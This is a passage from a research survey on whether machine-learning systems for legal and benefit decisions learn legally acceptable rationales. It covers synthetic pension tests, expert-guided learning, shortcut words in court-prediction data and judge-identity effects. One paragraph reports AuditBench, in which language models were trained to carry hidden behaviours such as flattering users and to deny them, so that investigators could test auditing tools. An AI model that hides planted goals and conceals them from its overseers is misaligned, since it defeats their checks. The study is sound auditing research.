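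In the distance example, the pair score for patient type and distance is 0.5 under the correct rule and 0.6 under the wrong one. Both scores are positive, so they show that the two facts work together, which the reversed network could not. They do not show whether the limit should be 50 miles or 40.

Tests of this kind have to make sure that the model follows the planted rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier tests that take the correct explanation from the data regardless of how the model behaves. If a tool had given age a low score on Bench-Capon's networks, a test based on the six conditions would have marked the tool wrong, although it would have described two of the networks correctly. Delaunay dealt with this problem by scoring the tools only where a model had followed its rule, which his smallest model did 34%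 of the time.

### Tools as a source of suspicions

Defenders of explanation tools can reply that a tool is useful if it gives an expert something to investigate, even if it does not deliver a verdict. In a well-known example from the LIME paper, an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and the explanation highlighted the snow in the background. People can see that snow is a bad reason without having a complete rule for recognising wolves, so partial knowledge can be enough to reject a rationale.

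There is also evidence that explanations contain more information than people notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between kinds of explanation. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a program, in place of a human judge, to tell the two groups apart using the explanations of 70 classifiers from each group, and tested it on the remaining 30 from each.

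Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heatmaps, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second collection, it succeeded even with images that did not contain the signal, where a person would see nothing suspicious. So the explanations contained evidence of the shortcut. But the program learned to detect that evidence from 140 classifiers that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on that signal. An agency that has only one benefit network and does not know what is wrong with it could not train such a program.

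In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how well an investigator can form suspicions. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. An investigating program, run by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that a behaviour had been planted but not which one, and could make ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58%, with a tool that generated varied prompts and collected the model's responses without looking inside the model.

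Tools that examined the models' internal workings raised the investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had simpler training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to turn into the right hypothesis, so a more capable investigator might do better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

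The best recent evidence for the defenders comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. A copy might underestimate the risk for a group of patients, reverse the effect of a known risk factor, or contain an implausible jump in risk at a certain age or blood pressure. The language model GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times. It could enter data for invented patients and see the predictions, but was not told that any flaws had been planted.

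GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the check could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra still listed at least one problem. Liu and Yang therefore recommend using such a system to propose problems and having a program check each one before a person reads it.

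This is good evidence that a tool can direct attention to a serious fault, but weaker evidence that it can do so without knowledge of the domain. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and GPT-6 Astra had to know how a factor should affect risk to recognise that a model had reversed the effect. A simpler program, written by people who knew the kinds of flaw and given a list of established risk factors, found all 24. A language model that knew the law could likewise recognise a wrong pension age, but it would then be supplying the independent knowledge that Bench-Capon thought necessary.

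Liu and Yang also asked whether the models without planted flaws had learned anything new about strokes. GPT-6 Astra extracted 601 relationships from them that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts. An unfamiliar pattern in a model may be a discovery, but it is much more likely to be noise. Medical researchers can check whether the pattern is real by following more patients. An agency that found one in a benefit network could not check it by collecting more decisions, because officials might have made the same mistake in all of them.

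## Giving the learner domain knowledge

The tests and tools described so far use knowledge of the law after a system has learned its rule. An expert can also supply some of that knowledge during training, to make a bad rationale less likely. Methods for doing this differ greatly in how much they require of the expert.

### A reason for one case

In argument-based machine learning, an expert explains a few individual decisions. Možina and colleagues illustrate this with three loan applications. A bank lent to Mrs Brown, who is rich and blond but does not pay regularly, and to Miss White, who is blond and pays regularly. It refused Mr Grey, who has grey hair, is not rich and does not pay regularly. The rule "lend to blond applicants" fits all three decisions.

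If the manager adds that Mrs Brown got the loan because she is rich, the program must produce at least one rule that covers her case and includes wealth among its conditions. "Lend to rich applicants" would qualify, but so would "lend to applicants who are rich and blond". The manager's reason ensures that the rule includes a relevant condition, but it doesn't exclude irrelevant ones.

The procedure runs in a loop:

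1. The program learns a set of if-then rules from the training cases.
2. It finds a problem case by repeatedly learning from 70% of the training cases, testing itself on the other 30%, and picking the case it most often gets wrong.
3. The expert gives a reason for the outcome of that case.
4. The program learns new rules from all the training cases, respecting every reason given so far.

The loop ends when the second step finds no more errors.

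Možina and colleagues tried this on 2,400 type A claims for the pension benefit, using 1,680 for training and 720 for testing. Bench-Capon, one of the team, knew the six conditions, but the colleagues who ran the learning program did not. Without any reasons from an expert, the program produced six rules that were 99% accurate. Four covered capital, age, absence and marriage fairly well, and a fifth refused claimants who had missed two particular years of contributions. The sixth wrongly refused everyone over 89, and none of the rules used distance.

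The expert's first reason was that a claimant had not paid contributions in three of the years, which led to two more contribution rules. The second reason was that the hospital was too far away for an in-patient's spouse. The program then dropped the rule about people over 89 and added one about distance. By the end it had 11 rules and made one mistake on the 720 test claims. Its distance limit was 735, while the limit used in this version of the data was 750. Možina and colleagues say the expert explained seven cases, but the rounds they describe include only six, the number also given in a later summary by Steging and colleagues.

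The contribution condition was still far from right. A claimant who has missed any two of the five years should be refused, which takes ten rules in this format, one for each pair of years. The program had only five rules, which missed 10 of the 26 contribution records that should lead to refusal, down from 18 before the expert helped. The system would still pay many people with too few contributions if they met the other conditions.

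The program never learned that men qualify later than women. Every man aged 60 to 64 in the training data also failed some other condition, so ignoring sex caused no errors. The loop therefore never selected any of these men as a problem case, and the expert had no reason to mention the pension age for men. Under the final rules, a man of 62 would qualify if he met the other five conditions. The method consults the expert only about errors, so it can miss the same faults that an accuracy score misses.

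Možina and colleagues also tested the method on training data with wrong decisions. They gave some of the cases a random outcome but did not alter the cases that came with reasons. About half of the random outcomes were right by chance, so the share of wrong outcomes was about half the share of randomized cases.

| Cases given a random outcome | Outcomes that are wrong, roughly | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
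|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

The reasons helped most when about a tenth of the outcomes were wrong. The Dutch research on social assistance suggested that at least a fifth of decisions were wrong. That corresponds to the last row, where the gain was less than two percentage points. The errors in this test were also random, whereas officials who misunderstand a rule repeat the same mistake.

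### Two offices argue about a claim

*PADUA* (Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen, 2009) addressed repeated mistakes of this kind by having two programs argue about a claim, each using the past decisions of a different benefit office. Each program starts without rules and searches its own records for facts that usually accompany an outcome. For example, one program proposed refusing a claimant who had not paid contributions in a certain year, because 73% of such claims in its records had been refused.

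The other program can reply with another fact about the claimant that makes refusal less likely, or with a stronger pattern that favours payment. The programs take turns until one has no permitted reply left and loses.

The test used a fictional housing benefit for pensioners, which resembles the hospital benefit but has different conditions. One office wrongly paid men from the age of 60. The other wrongly extended an exception for members of the armed forces to diplomats and merchant sailors. A third of the 1,500 decisions in each office's records were wrong.

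The system decided about 96% of claims correctly when the first office's program argued for payment, and about 93% when the second office's program did. Two conventional learning programs, trained on the combined records, scored 96% and 91%, so the argument did not clearly improve accuracy. It was more useful for finding doubtful claims. Wardeh and colleagues ran each argument twice on 1,500 new claims, with the programs swapping sides. Only five claims were decided wrongly both times, and the two runs disagreed on about 19%. An agency could send the claims they disagreed on to an expert instead of checking a random tenth of its decisions, which is current practice according to the study.

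This works because each office decided correctly on the point that the other got wrong. If both had paid men from the age of 60, neither program would have had records that contradicted the mistake. The other office's practice is a good substitute for the correct rule only where that office applies the law correctly.

The programs also had difficulty with contributions. This benefit required payments in three of the last five years, and one claimant had paid in only two. After 30 moves, the programs wrongly decided to pay him. The winning argument was based on his age, residence, income, capital and one year in which he had paid. Almost 97% of claims with those features had succeeded, but the argument left out the three-year requirement, which he did not meet.

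Wardeh and colleagues then had the programs settle whether the claimant met the contribution condition before arguing about the benefit. This time the programs reached the right decision in eight moves. But someone had to know that the separate years belonged to one condition, and the records had to show whether earlier claimants had met it.

### A set of boundary cases

An expert who knows all the conditions can design training cases that each fail on only one of them, as in type B data. In 2023, Steging and colleagues asked whether this still helps when the data are as poor as legal data often are. They used a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had broken the article down into 32 yes-or-no factors grouped under five issues. In this model, there is a violation only if all five issues are true.

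The researchers first trained networks on 5,000 artificial cases. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled here so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, these networks averaged 99.49 on ordinary cases, but 93.09 and 94.94 on the test sets dedicated to the two most complicated issues. The researchers then trained networks on 5,000 tailored cases, in which every case without a violation failed on exactly one issue. These networks scored 98.34 and 99.08 on the dedicated sets and 99.90 on ordinary cases. For the pension benefit, by contrast, improving the rationale had slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary cases.

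Next, they reduced the number of training cases to as few as ten, reversed some of the facts, or replaced some with "unknown", making one type of change at a time. Tailored cases gave better results for every size of training set, and the advantage was greatest for small ones. Tailored cases also helped however many facts were missing, until nothing was left to learn from. With reversed facts, the advantage on ordinary cases lasted until about 30% of the facts were wrong, or roughly ten of the 32 in each case.

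These results are encouraging for developers with poor data, but the flaws in the data were artificial. The researchers reversed facts at random and kept the outcomes, and they acknowledge that reversing outcomes might be more realistic. They also used the complete legal model to generate the tailored cases. An agency that already had such a model could generate 40,000 cases as easily as 200, but one with 200 real cases would need someone to analyse each case before it could pick out those that fail on a single issue.

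### Experts write the structure

If experts have already written such a model, a system can use it directly to reach the decision. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) proposed such a system for Article 6 in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*. Language models read the facts of a real case and judge which factors apply, and fixed logic works out the verdict from those factors. A reader can then trace the verdict back through the issues to the factors.

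Their version of the structure has five issues, 18 intermediate factors and 34 detailed ones. To train the models, they recruited 27 final-year law students, who labelled 695 cases by reading the court's reasoning, but the models received only the facts. The table compares the models' average accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer.

| Level of the structure | Accuracy of the models | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | Matthews coefficient of the models |
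|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 81.0% | 78.9% | 34 |
| Intermediate factors | 88.2% | 89.0% | 30 |
| Detailed factors | 88.2% | 90.0% | 32 |

Most factors are irrelevant to most cases, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would look accurate. The Matthews coefficients show that the models had learned something, but not much. The task was also easier than a full system's, because Mumford and colleagues merged the labels "satisfied" and "not satisfied", so the models judged only whether a factor was relevant. A model could correctly label the length of the proceedings as relevant without judging whether they took too long. The study therefore did not test whether the system would reach the right verdict.

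More recent language models can answer such questions without training on labelled cases. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested this on a German law against incitement to hatred. A lawyer draws the law as a tree of conditions, and a language model answers only the yes-or-no questions at the ends of the branches. One example is a social media post saying that ethnic Germans deserve to be wiped out. The post calls for violence against a protected group, but von Cossel considers it unlikely to disturb the public peace because Germans are the majority in Germany. The tree therefore classifies this offensive post as legal.

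When the models judged the posts freely, 34% to 49% of the posts they flagged were illegal. With the tree, 80% to 86% were, and the models still found 82% to 89% of the illegal posts. This is a large improvement, although von Cossel is also affiliated with the company behind the method.

*Machina Pauliana*, the system for Dutch insolvency law, had more trouble with open texture. An insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar helped write its rules, and language models answered the questions that depend on case law. The system got six or seven of ten verdicts right, depending on the model and how many earlier judgments it was given. Most of the ten cases came from a law journal that publishes notable disputes, so they were probably harder than usual.

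The models did worst on questions about whether the parties knew, or should have known, that a transaction would harm creditors, where at most 16% of their "yes" answers were right. In one case, two models cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions about whether creditors had suffered harm. The court agreed with one of them, but the researchers considered both positions defensible.

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) argues that in systems of this kind, the final output describes a valid logical proof and is not a hallucination. A valid proof can still start from a false answer about what a debtor knew. The written structure ensures that the system applies every condition in it and combines them correctly, but not that the model has an acceptable rationale for each answer. Mumford and colleagues acknowledge that good performance would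 not guarantee that their models choose factors for the right reasons.

### Whether the labour comes back

An early attraction of neural networks was that nobody had to understand the domain, and all these methods lose some of that advantage. Even removing irrelevant signals requires an expert to judge which ones are irrelevant.

| Method | What the expert supplies | A fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|
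| Argument-based learning | A reason for each problem case | A missing condition that causes no errors in the data |
| Argument between two offices | Names for concepts, and rulings on disputed claims | A mistake that both offices make |
| Tailored training cases | Cases that each fail on one condition | A condition the network learns only approximately |
| Written structure with a language model | The conditions and how they combine | A wrong answer about a single factor |

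The objection that giving the learner domain knowledge brings back the labour is right for the pension benefit. Možina and colleagues list eight short rules that describe the benefit almost completely, and writing them down takes less effort than explaining problem cases to a program that still gets the rules wrong. Steging and colleagues also concede that the legal model behind their artificial cases would beat their networks on performance, rationale and explainability.

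The objection is weaker where officials can explain a decision but cannot state a general rule. For example, an official may be able to say why a particular hospital stay was good cause for a late claim, but not how to define good cause. Možina and colleagues point out that legal decisions usually come with some justification, so the reasons may already be on file. Their program then saves work by picking out the few files worth reading. But the reasons must be correct, and some officials may have written theirs to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

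A written structure takes more work at the start, but one structure can be used for thousands of claims. Labelling cases can take even more work. The 27 law students each spent two hours on it on four evenings, for a total of 216 hours. Training newer language models requires much less labelling, but developers still need labelled cases to test the models' answers.

Language models can also help write the structure. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes one system that uses them to turn statutes into formal definitions. It also describes RLJP, in which a model drafts rules from statutes and precedents and the system then refines them. A lawyer has less work reviewing a draft than writing one from scratch, but needs the same knowledge of the law to notice a mistake.

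A written structure is also easier to keep up to date. If the legislature raises the pension age, a programmer can change one number. A network trained on past decisions can't be updated until decisions have been made under the new law or an expert has constructed examples.

An agency that wants to check a system's rationale needs much of this expert work anyway, because dedicated test sets require the same knowledge. But if the training and test cases both rely on one expert's account, and that expert forgot the distance condition, both sets would omit it. The system could then score 100% on every test and still pay people who are legally ineligible.

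## Predicting court decisions and comparing the model's evidence with the lawyers'

Researchers who study real court decisions have no formula for marking each case right or wrong, so they treat the court's recorded decision as the correct answer and judge the model's rationale against a lawyer's view of which facts matter. Typically, a lawyer reads the facts of a case and highlights the relevant passages. These highlights are called expert annotations. The researchers then use an attribution tool to find the passages that most influenced the model's prediction, and measure how much the two sets overlap.

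Even the facts are less reliable here than in the pension experiment, where a program generated them before deciding each claim. A court publishes its account of the facts as part of its judgment, and the people writing that account usually know who won by the time they finish it.

### Classifying published judgments and forecasting new ones

Many researchers claim that their models predict court decisions with about 80% accuracy. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, object that most of these models only classify decisions that courts have already made. Forecasting a decision requires documents written before it, but these models use text that the court published with the decision, usually the section on the facts. This text may hint at the verdict even after researchers remove it, because the court's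 staff may have left out facts that turned out not to matter and emphasised those that did. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, add that developers need to understand their legal data to know which task they can perform.

France's Court of Cassation introduces an appellant's argument with one set phrase when it rejects the appeal and a slightly different one when it overturns the lower court's ruling, as Zambrano (2025) explains in *The Judge Variable*. Models trained on 126,000 of the court's decisions reached up to 98.6% accuracy, and Zambrano suspects that they had picked up such drafting habits. A model that had learned these habits could predict the outcome without any information about the dispute.

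Medvedeva and colleagues compared the two tasks using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. For some applications, the court sends the government a summary of the facts and a list of questions, often years before it gives judgment, and it publishes these documents. The researchers trained models to forecast decisions from the early summaries and to classify decisions in the same cases from the facts sections of the final judgments. They found forecasting much harder.

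The difference does not prove that the classifiers used shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) points out that documents written before a decision may also lack legally relevant information. The European Court's early summaries give the applicant's version of events, while its final judgments also include the state's. A judge who heard only the applicant would presumably make more mistakes too.

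Some forecasts are also less impressive than their accuracy suggests. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, a model that used only information available in advance correctly forecast about 70% of US Supreme Court decisions. But the court mostly agrees to hear cases with a plausible reason to reverse the lower court. Zambrano notes that always predicting a win for the party that asked for the review is right nearly 68% of the time.

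### The word "represented"

T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found a shortcut in a public collection of about 11,000 cases. Models trained on it had to predict whether the court had found a violation of at least one article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Half of the 7,100 training cases were labelled "violation" and half "non-violation". However, 2,608 of the 3,549 non-violation cases were inadmissible, which means the court had rejected them without examining whether the state had violated anyone's rights. For example, the applicant might have missed the deadline or failed to go through the national courts first.

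In nearly all inadmissible cases, the facts section opens with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases, this information is in a separate section on procedure, which the collection leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" appears in 68% of the non-violation texts but only 17% of the violation texts. A rule that predicted "non-violation" whenever this word appeared, and "violation" otherwise, would therefore be right in about three quarters of the training cases.

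Paragraph numbers were another shortcut. The procedure section comes first in an admissible case, so the facts section starts at a higher number. The first paragraph number in the text averaged 6.1 for violations and 1.8 for non-violations.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all outcomes, where 100 is perfect. The F1 score for an outcome combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct with the share of cases with that outcome that the model identifies. A network trained on text with paragraph numbers scored 81, but its score fell to 51 when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases only. A new network trained and tested without the numbers scored 83. The first network had therefore depended heavily on the numbers, although a network could do just as well without them.

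The researchers also inserted the word "represented" into the facts of cases in which the court had found a violation, and trained networks changed their answer. Even a tester with very little legal knowledge can recognise this as a fault, because the word should not affect the decision. The pension networks had the opposite fault of leaving out relevant conditions.

### Having an expert sort the predictive words

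An expert may not think of a signal like "represented" in advance, so T.Y.S.S and colleagues used a simple program to suggest candidates:

1. The program trains a small decision tree, which predicts the outcome by asking up to three yes-or-no questions in a row about whether a certain word is in the text.
2. It records the words that the tree used, deletes them from the data, trains another tree, and repeats the process.
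3. An expert on the court divides the recorded words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones.
4. The researchers retrain the neural network in a way that discourages it from relying on the irrelevant words.

In the task of predicting whether there was any violation, the expert rejected eight words judged unable to form part of legal reasoning by themselves: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". In a task about specific articles, the expert also rejected "religious", reasoning that the legally relevant word in "religious freedom" is "freedom". Another lawyer might have kept it, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues acknowledge that experts may divide such a list differently.

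The fourth step, adversarial training, treats the network as two parts. One part turns the text into an internal summary made of numbers, and the other predicts the outcome from that summary. The researchers attach extra predictors, which try to work out from the same summary whether the irrelevant words were in the text, how long the text was, and which country the applicant was complaining about. None of these should affect the outcome. Training then adjusts the part that produces the summary to make this quantity as small as possible:

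error on the outcome − λ₁ × error on the words − λ₂ × error on the length − λ₃ × error on the country

The λs are positive numbers that set how much each extra predictor counts. Because the extra predictors' errors are subtracted, training adjusts the summary to help predict the outcome while making the words, length and country harder to predict. Meanwhile, the extra predictors keep learning to predict them better. If training succeeds, the summary retains little trace of the irrelevant signals.

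To see whether this improved the rationale, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced each network with those an expert had marked. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, for example, they calculated what percentage of the network's top ten the expert had also marked. The table gives the averages on test cases.

| What the network predicted | Random paragraphs | Original network | Paragraph numbers removed | All corrections |
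|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles the applicant relied on | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given those the applicant relied on | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

When the original network predicted whether there had been any violation, its top paragraphs matched the expert's hardly more often than randomly chosen ones would have. The corrections improved agreement in every task, but the expert still had not marked most of the network's top paragraphs. Its macro-F1 for any violation barely changed, from 81.2 to 81.5.

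The improvement is somewhat uncertain. The comparison used a few dozen annotated cases, and the standard errors were about three points. For the three tasks about specific articles, the annotations came from an earlier project whose annotator had marked the paragraphs indicating which articles an applicant could rely on. T.Y.S.S and colleagues assumed that the same paragraphs would be relevant to whether the state had violated those articles.

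The method can also miss shortcuts. It looks for single words, so it would not list a signal that depends on a combination of words that are harmless on their own. In the task of predicting which articles the applicant relied on, the researchers deleted predictive words, but the trees used other words instead and did almost as well as before. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that the corrected networks had come to rely partly on other irrelevant signals that the method had not revealed.

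### Two experts marking the same facts

An agreement score of this kind treats one lawyer's annotations as correct. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, therefore asked two experts in international human rights law to annotate the same 40 cases. Many applicants relied on more than one article, so the cases yielded 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the words in the facts that supported their prediction.

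The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts' scores averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 were above 0.4.

The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. In a single case with these figures, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that both experts had marked about 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 expected by chance. They would have agreed on 80% of the words, but mainly because both left most of the text unmarked. These calculations ignore the study's exclusion of very common words such as "the".

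Some of the disagreement came from the task. The court's database often records an applicant's main complaint and leaves out secondary ones, which the researchers had to add by hand. Kappa averaged 0.086 for these omitted complaints and 0.278 for the rest. It was also low for Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, because the article has many parts and the experts did not know which one the applicant had in mind. Clearer instructions would probably help, but agreement was low even for the complaints that the database had not omitted.

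The law also leaves room for disagreement. The convention uses abstract language so that it can apply to many situations, and more than one argument may support the same outcome. The experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges, although Xu and colleagues had expected them to agree less. The researchers suggest later rulings may have settled questions that were difficult at the time.

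They also report, with some surprise, that the experts agreed more about the relevant words when they predicted different outcomes. Their description of how they coded the predictions implies the opposite, so this finding is doubtful. But two lawyers can pick out the same fact and draw different conclusions from it.

If a model copied one expert's annotations exactly, it would score only 0.24 on average against the other expert's. The models Xu and colleagues tested scored between 0.09 and 0.12. Disagreement between lawyers therefore explains part of the gap between models and lawyers, but probably not all of it. The attribution tool may also have contributed by misidentifying the words the models relied on.

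When the researchers also gave the models the text of the relevant article, the models' macro-F1 for prediction rose from about 75 to more than 80, but their agreement with each expert, measured by kappa, rose by less than 0.005.

Low agreement with one lawyer is therefore weak evidence that a model's rationale is unacceptable, since another qualified lawyer might also score low. But the experts disagreed only about which of many arguably relevant facts to highlight, and both would very likely reject a paragraph number as a reason to find a violation. Like other partial knowledge of a rule, their judgments are more useful for rejecting a signal than for approving a whole rationale.

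Even if a model and a lawyer picked out exactly the same passages, the model's reasons could still be unacceptable. Both might choose the sentence that says how long a prisoner spent in a crowded cell, while the model treats a longer stay as favouring the state. Xu and colleagues note that highlighted passages do not show how the evidence leads to the outcome, and suggest asking experts to write out their reasons.

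### Giveaway phrases in employment tribunal judgments

Watson and colleagues studied 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal claims. For each claim, their models received a few words describing it, such as "discrimination due to age", and a roughly 80-word summary of the facts. The models predicted whether the claimant had won, lost or received some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence.

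A language model had written the summaries from the published judgments and had been told to leave out the outcome. Human annotators checked the 1,128 test claims, and in 289 of them, about a quarter, at least one annotator found language that revealed the outcome. Nearly all the trained classifiers scored higher on these claims than on the rest.

To find out how much such language contributed, the researchers used a simple model that assigns weights to 5,000 three-word phrases. They had the language model DeepSeek mark the giveaways, and it marked 200, including "claimant failed to", which probably came from the tribunal's findings. The researchers then removed these phrases in different ways.

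| Who or what made the predictions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model trained and tested with all phrases | 62.27 |
| The same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Model trained on only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| Legal experts who read the same descriptions and summaries | about 51 |

The experts were law PhD students who specialised in employment law. The model's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it had a better grasp of employment law than they did, because the model that used only the 200 giveaway phrases beat them too. The models had also learned from 32,030 past claims how often different kinds of claim succeed.

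### What the small loss means

Retraining without the 200 phrases lowered the score by only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use giveaways when available but can still find genuine legal signals without them. The retrained model may instead have relied on giveaways that were not among the 200 phrases.

The researchers' check of the list makes this a serious possibility. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged 30 of the phrases and agreed on 22 (73%). DeepSeek's labels matched the PhD candidate's on 20 (67%). They matched the professor's on 16 (53%), which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

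Ten of the 30 phrases came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had not marked. If even one of those ten was a giveaway, there could be hundreds more among the 4,800, although a sample of ten is too small for a reliable estimate. Phrases also overlap, so removing "claimant failed to" from the model's list leaves "failed to establish" on it unless someone has marked that as well. In the decision trees for the European Court, other words easily replaced deleted ones.

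The list probably has errors in the other direction too. "Unauthorised deduction from" is one of the marked phrases that pointed strongly to a win. But an unauthorised deduction from wages is also a kind of claim, so a worker could use these words before the case was decided. The phrase may predict a win because such claims often succeed. In that case, some of the 56.07 points came from information available before the decision rather than from giveaways.

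The sizes of the losses do not show whether the model's reasons are acceptable either. If we treat macro-F1 like ordinary accuracy, a loss of 0.65 points is about seven of the 1,128 test claims. Even the model trained with the 200 phrases lost only 1.42 points when the researchers removed them from the test claims, so it had plenty of other signals to use. The experiment does not show whether those signals are legitimate, though it seems likely that some are and some are not.

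The forms that workers and employers submit before the hearing would be better evidence, but researchers can rarely get them. It would also help to test the retrained model separately on the 839 claims in which no annotator found a giveaway.

Even if all the remaining signals had been available in advance, the model's rationale might not be acceptable. Suppose claims about unpaid wages succeed more often than claims about discrimination. A lawyer can reasonably use this fact to forecast the outcome of a wage claim, but a tribunal cannot use it to decide the claim, because it has to determine whether this employer owed this worker the money.

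### Who the judge is

A forecaster might also use the judge's identity, which a court could not give as a reason. Zambrano examined how well the judge's identity predicts outcomes in 18,937 French appeal court rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both after the parents separate. French law makes it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms.

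Thirteen judges had each made more than 300 of these rulings. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of them and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. Although the general model had learned from many times more rulings, with one learning method each of the 13 judges' own models did better than it on that judge's rulings. With each of two other methods, the judge's own model did better for nine of the 13.

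The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. The test sets for individual judges had only 62 to 165 rulings each. Zambrano highlights a macro-F1 of 92.85 for the best single-judge model, compared with 82.63 for the general model, but the two models were tested on different rulings. In a second run with the same learning method, both models predicted the rulings of the judge whose model had scored 92.85, and the general model scored higher, with 88.59 compared with 86.54.

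Siblings may also have affected the results, because each child in a family counts as a separate ruling. Judging by the sizes of the test sets, Zambrano seems to have set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings, not a fifth of the families. If so, a judge's own model could have been trained on one child and tested on a sibling. Siblings probably often get the same result, so this would have helped the judge's own model but not the general one, which was trained on other judges' families.

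Zambrano also describes two earlier studies that support the same conclusion. In one, a model given only the judges' surnames correctly predicted 65% of outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. In the other, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) found that the date of an asylum hearing and the identity of the judge contributed more to a model's predictions than the applicant's credibility or grounds for fearing persecution. The model's F1 score rose from 89.8 to 93.8 when they restricted the data to six judges who granted asylum unusually often or unusually rarely. Zambrano thinks the score rose because these judges' habits were easier to learn, in which case the model became more accurate without getting better at law.

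The custody models also show how little a legally important fact can affect a score. Zambrano removed all information about the parents' conduct, including violence, neglect and addiction. With one learning method, the general model scored 0.80 without this information and 0.79 with it. Removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes lowered the score to 0.61. The requests are a proper basis for a ruling, because French judges may decide only within the limits of what the parties ask for. But the law also allows judges to consider violence between the parents.

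This does not show that the judges ignored violence. The rulings mention abuse by the father in 6.9% of cases and by the mother in 2.1%. Abuse could be decisive in many of those cases and still make little difference to the overall score, as with distance in the pension benefit. Abuse may also affect what the parents request.

### Whether the recorded decisions have acceptable reasons

If outcomes depend on the judge, a model that uses the judge's identity describes the court correctly. There is then reason to doubt both the model's rationale and the decisions that researchers have been using as correct answers.

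Differences between judges do not prove that their reasons are bad. The French Civil Code lists considerations for deciding where a child should live but does not assign them weights, so one judge may lawfully give more weight to the child's wishes and another to the distance from school. The 13 judges also worked in different cities and may have seen different kinds of families. Zambrano's models accounted only for the facts that a language model had extracted from the judgments.

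The evidence from asylum law is more troubling. Barale and colleagues found that judges who rarely granted asylum heard a disproportionate share of the claims by vulnerable people. According to Zambrano, results for LGBTQIA+ applicants were 54% better before judges who often granted asylum. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 58.54% of the variability in US asylum decisions to partisanship, which does not mean that 58.54% of the decisions were partisan. Still, a judge's political leaning could not justify refusing someone asylum. Barale and colleagues caution that statistics alone cannot rule out a legitimate cause for a difference in outcomes.

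When recorded decisions depend partly on which judge heard the case, a model that applied the same standard to every applicant would have a better rationale but lower accuracy, because it would match fewer of those decisions. Low overlap with lawyers' annotations is also harder to interpret. The model's evidence may not reflect the judges' reasons, or the judges may have decided on grounds that the lawyers would not accept.

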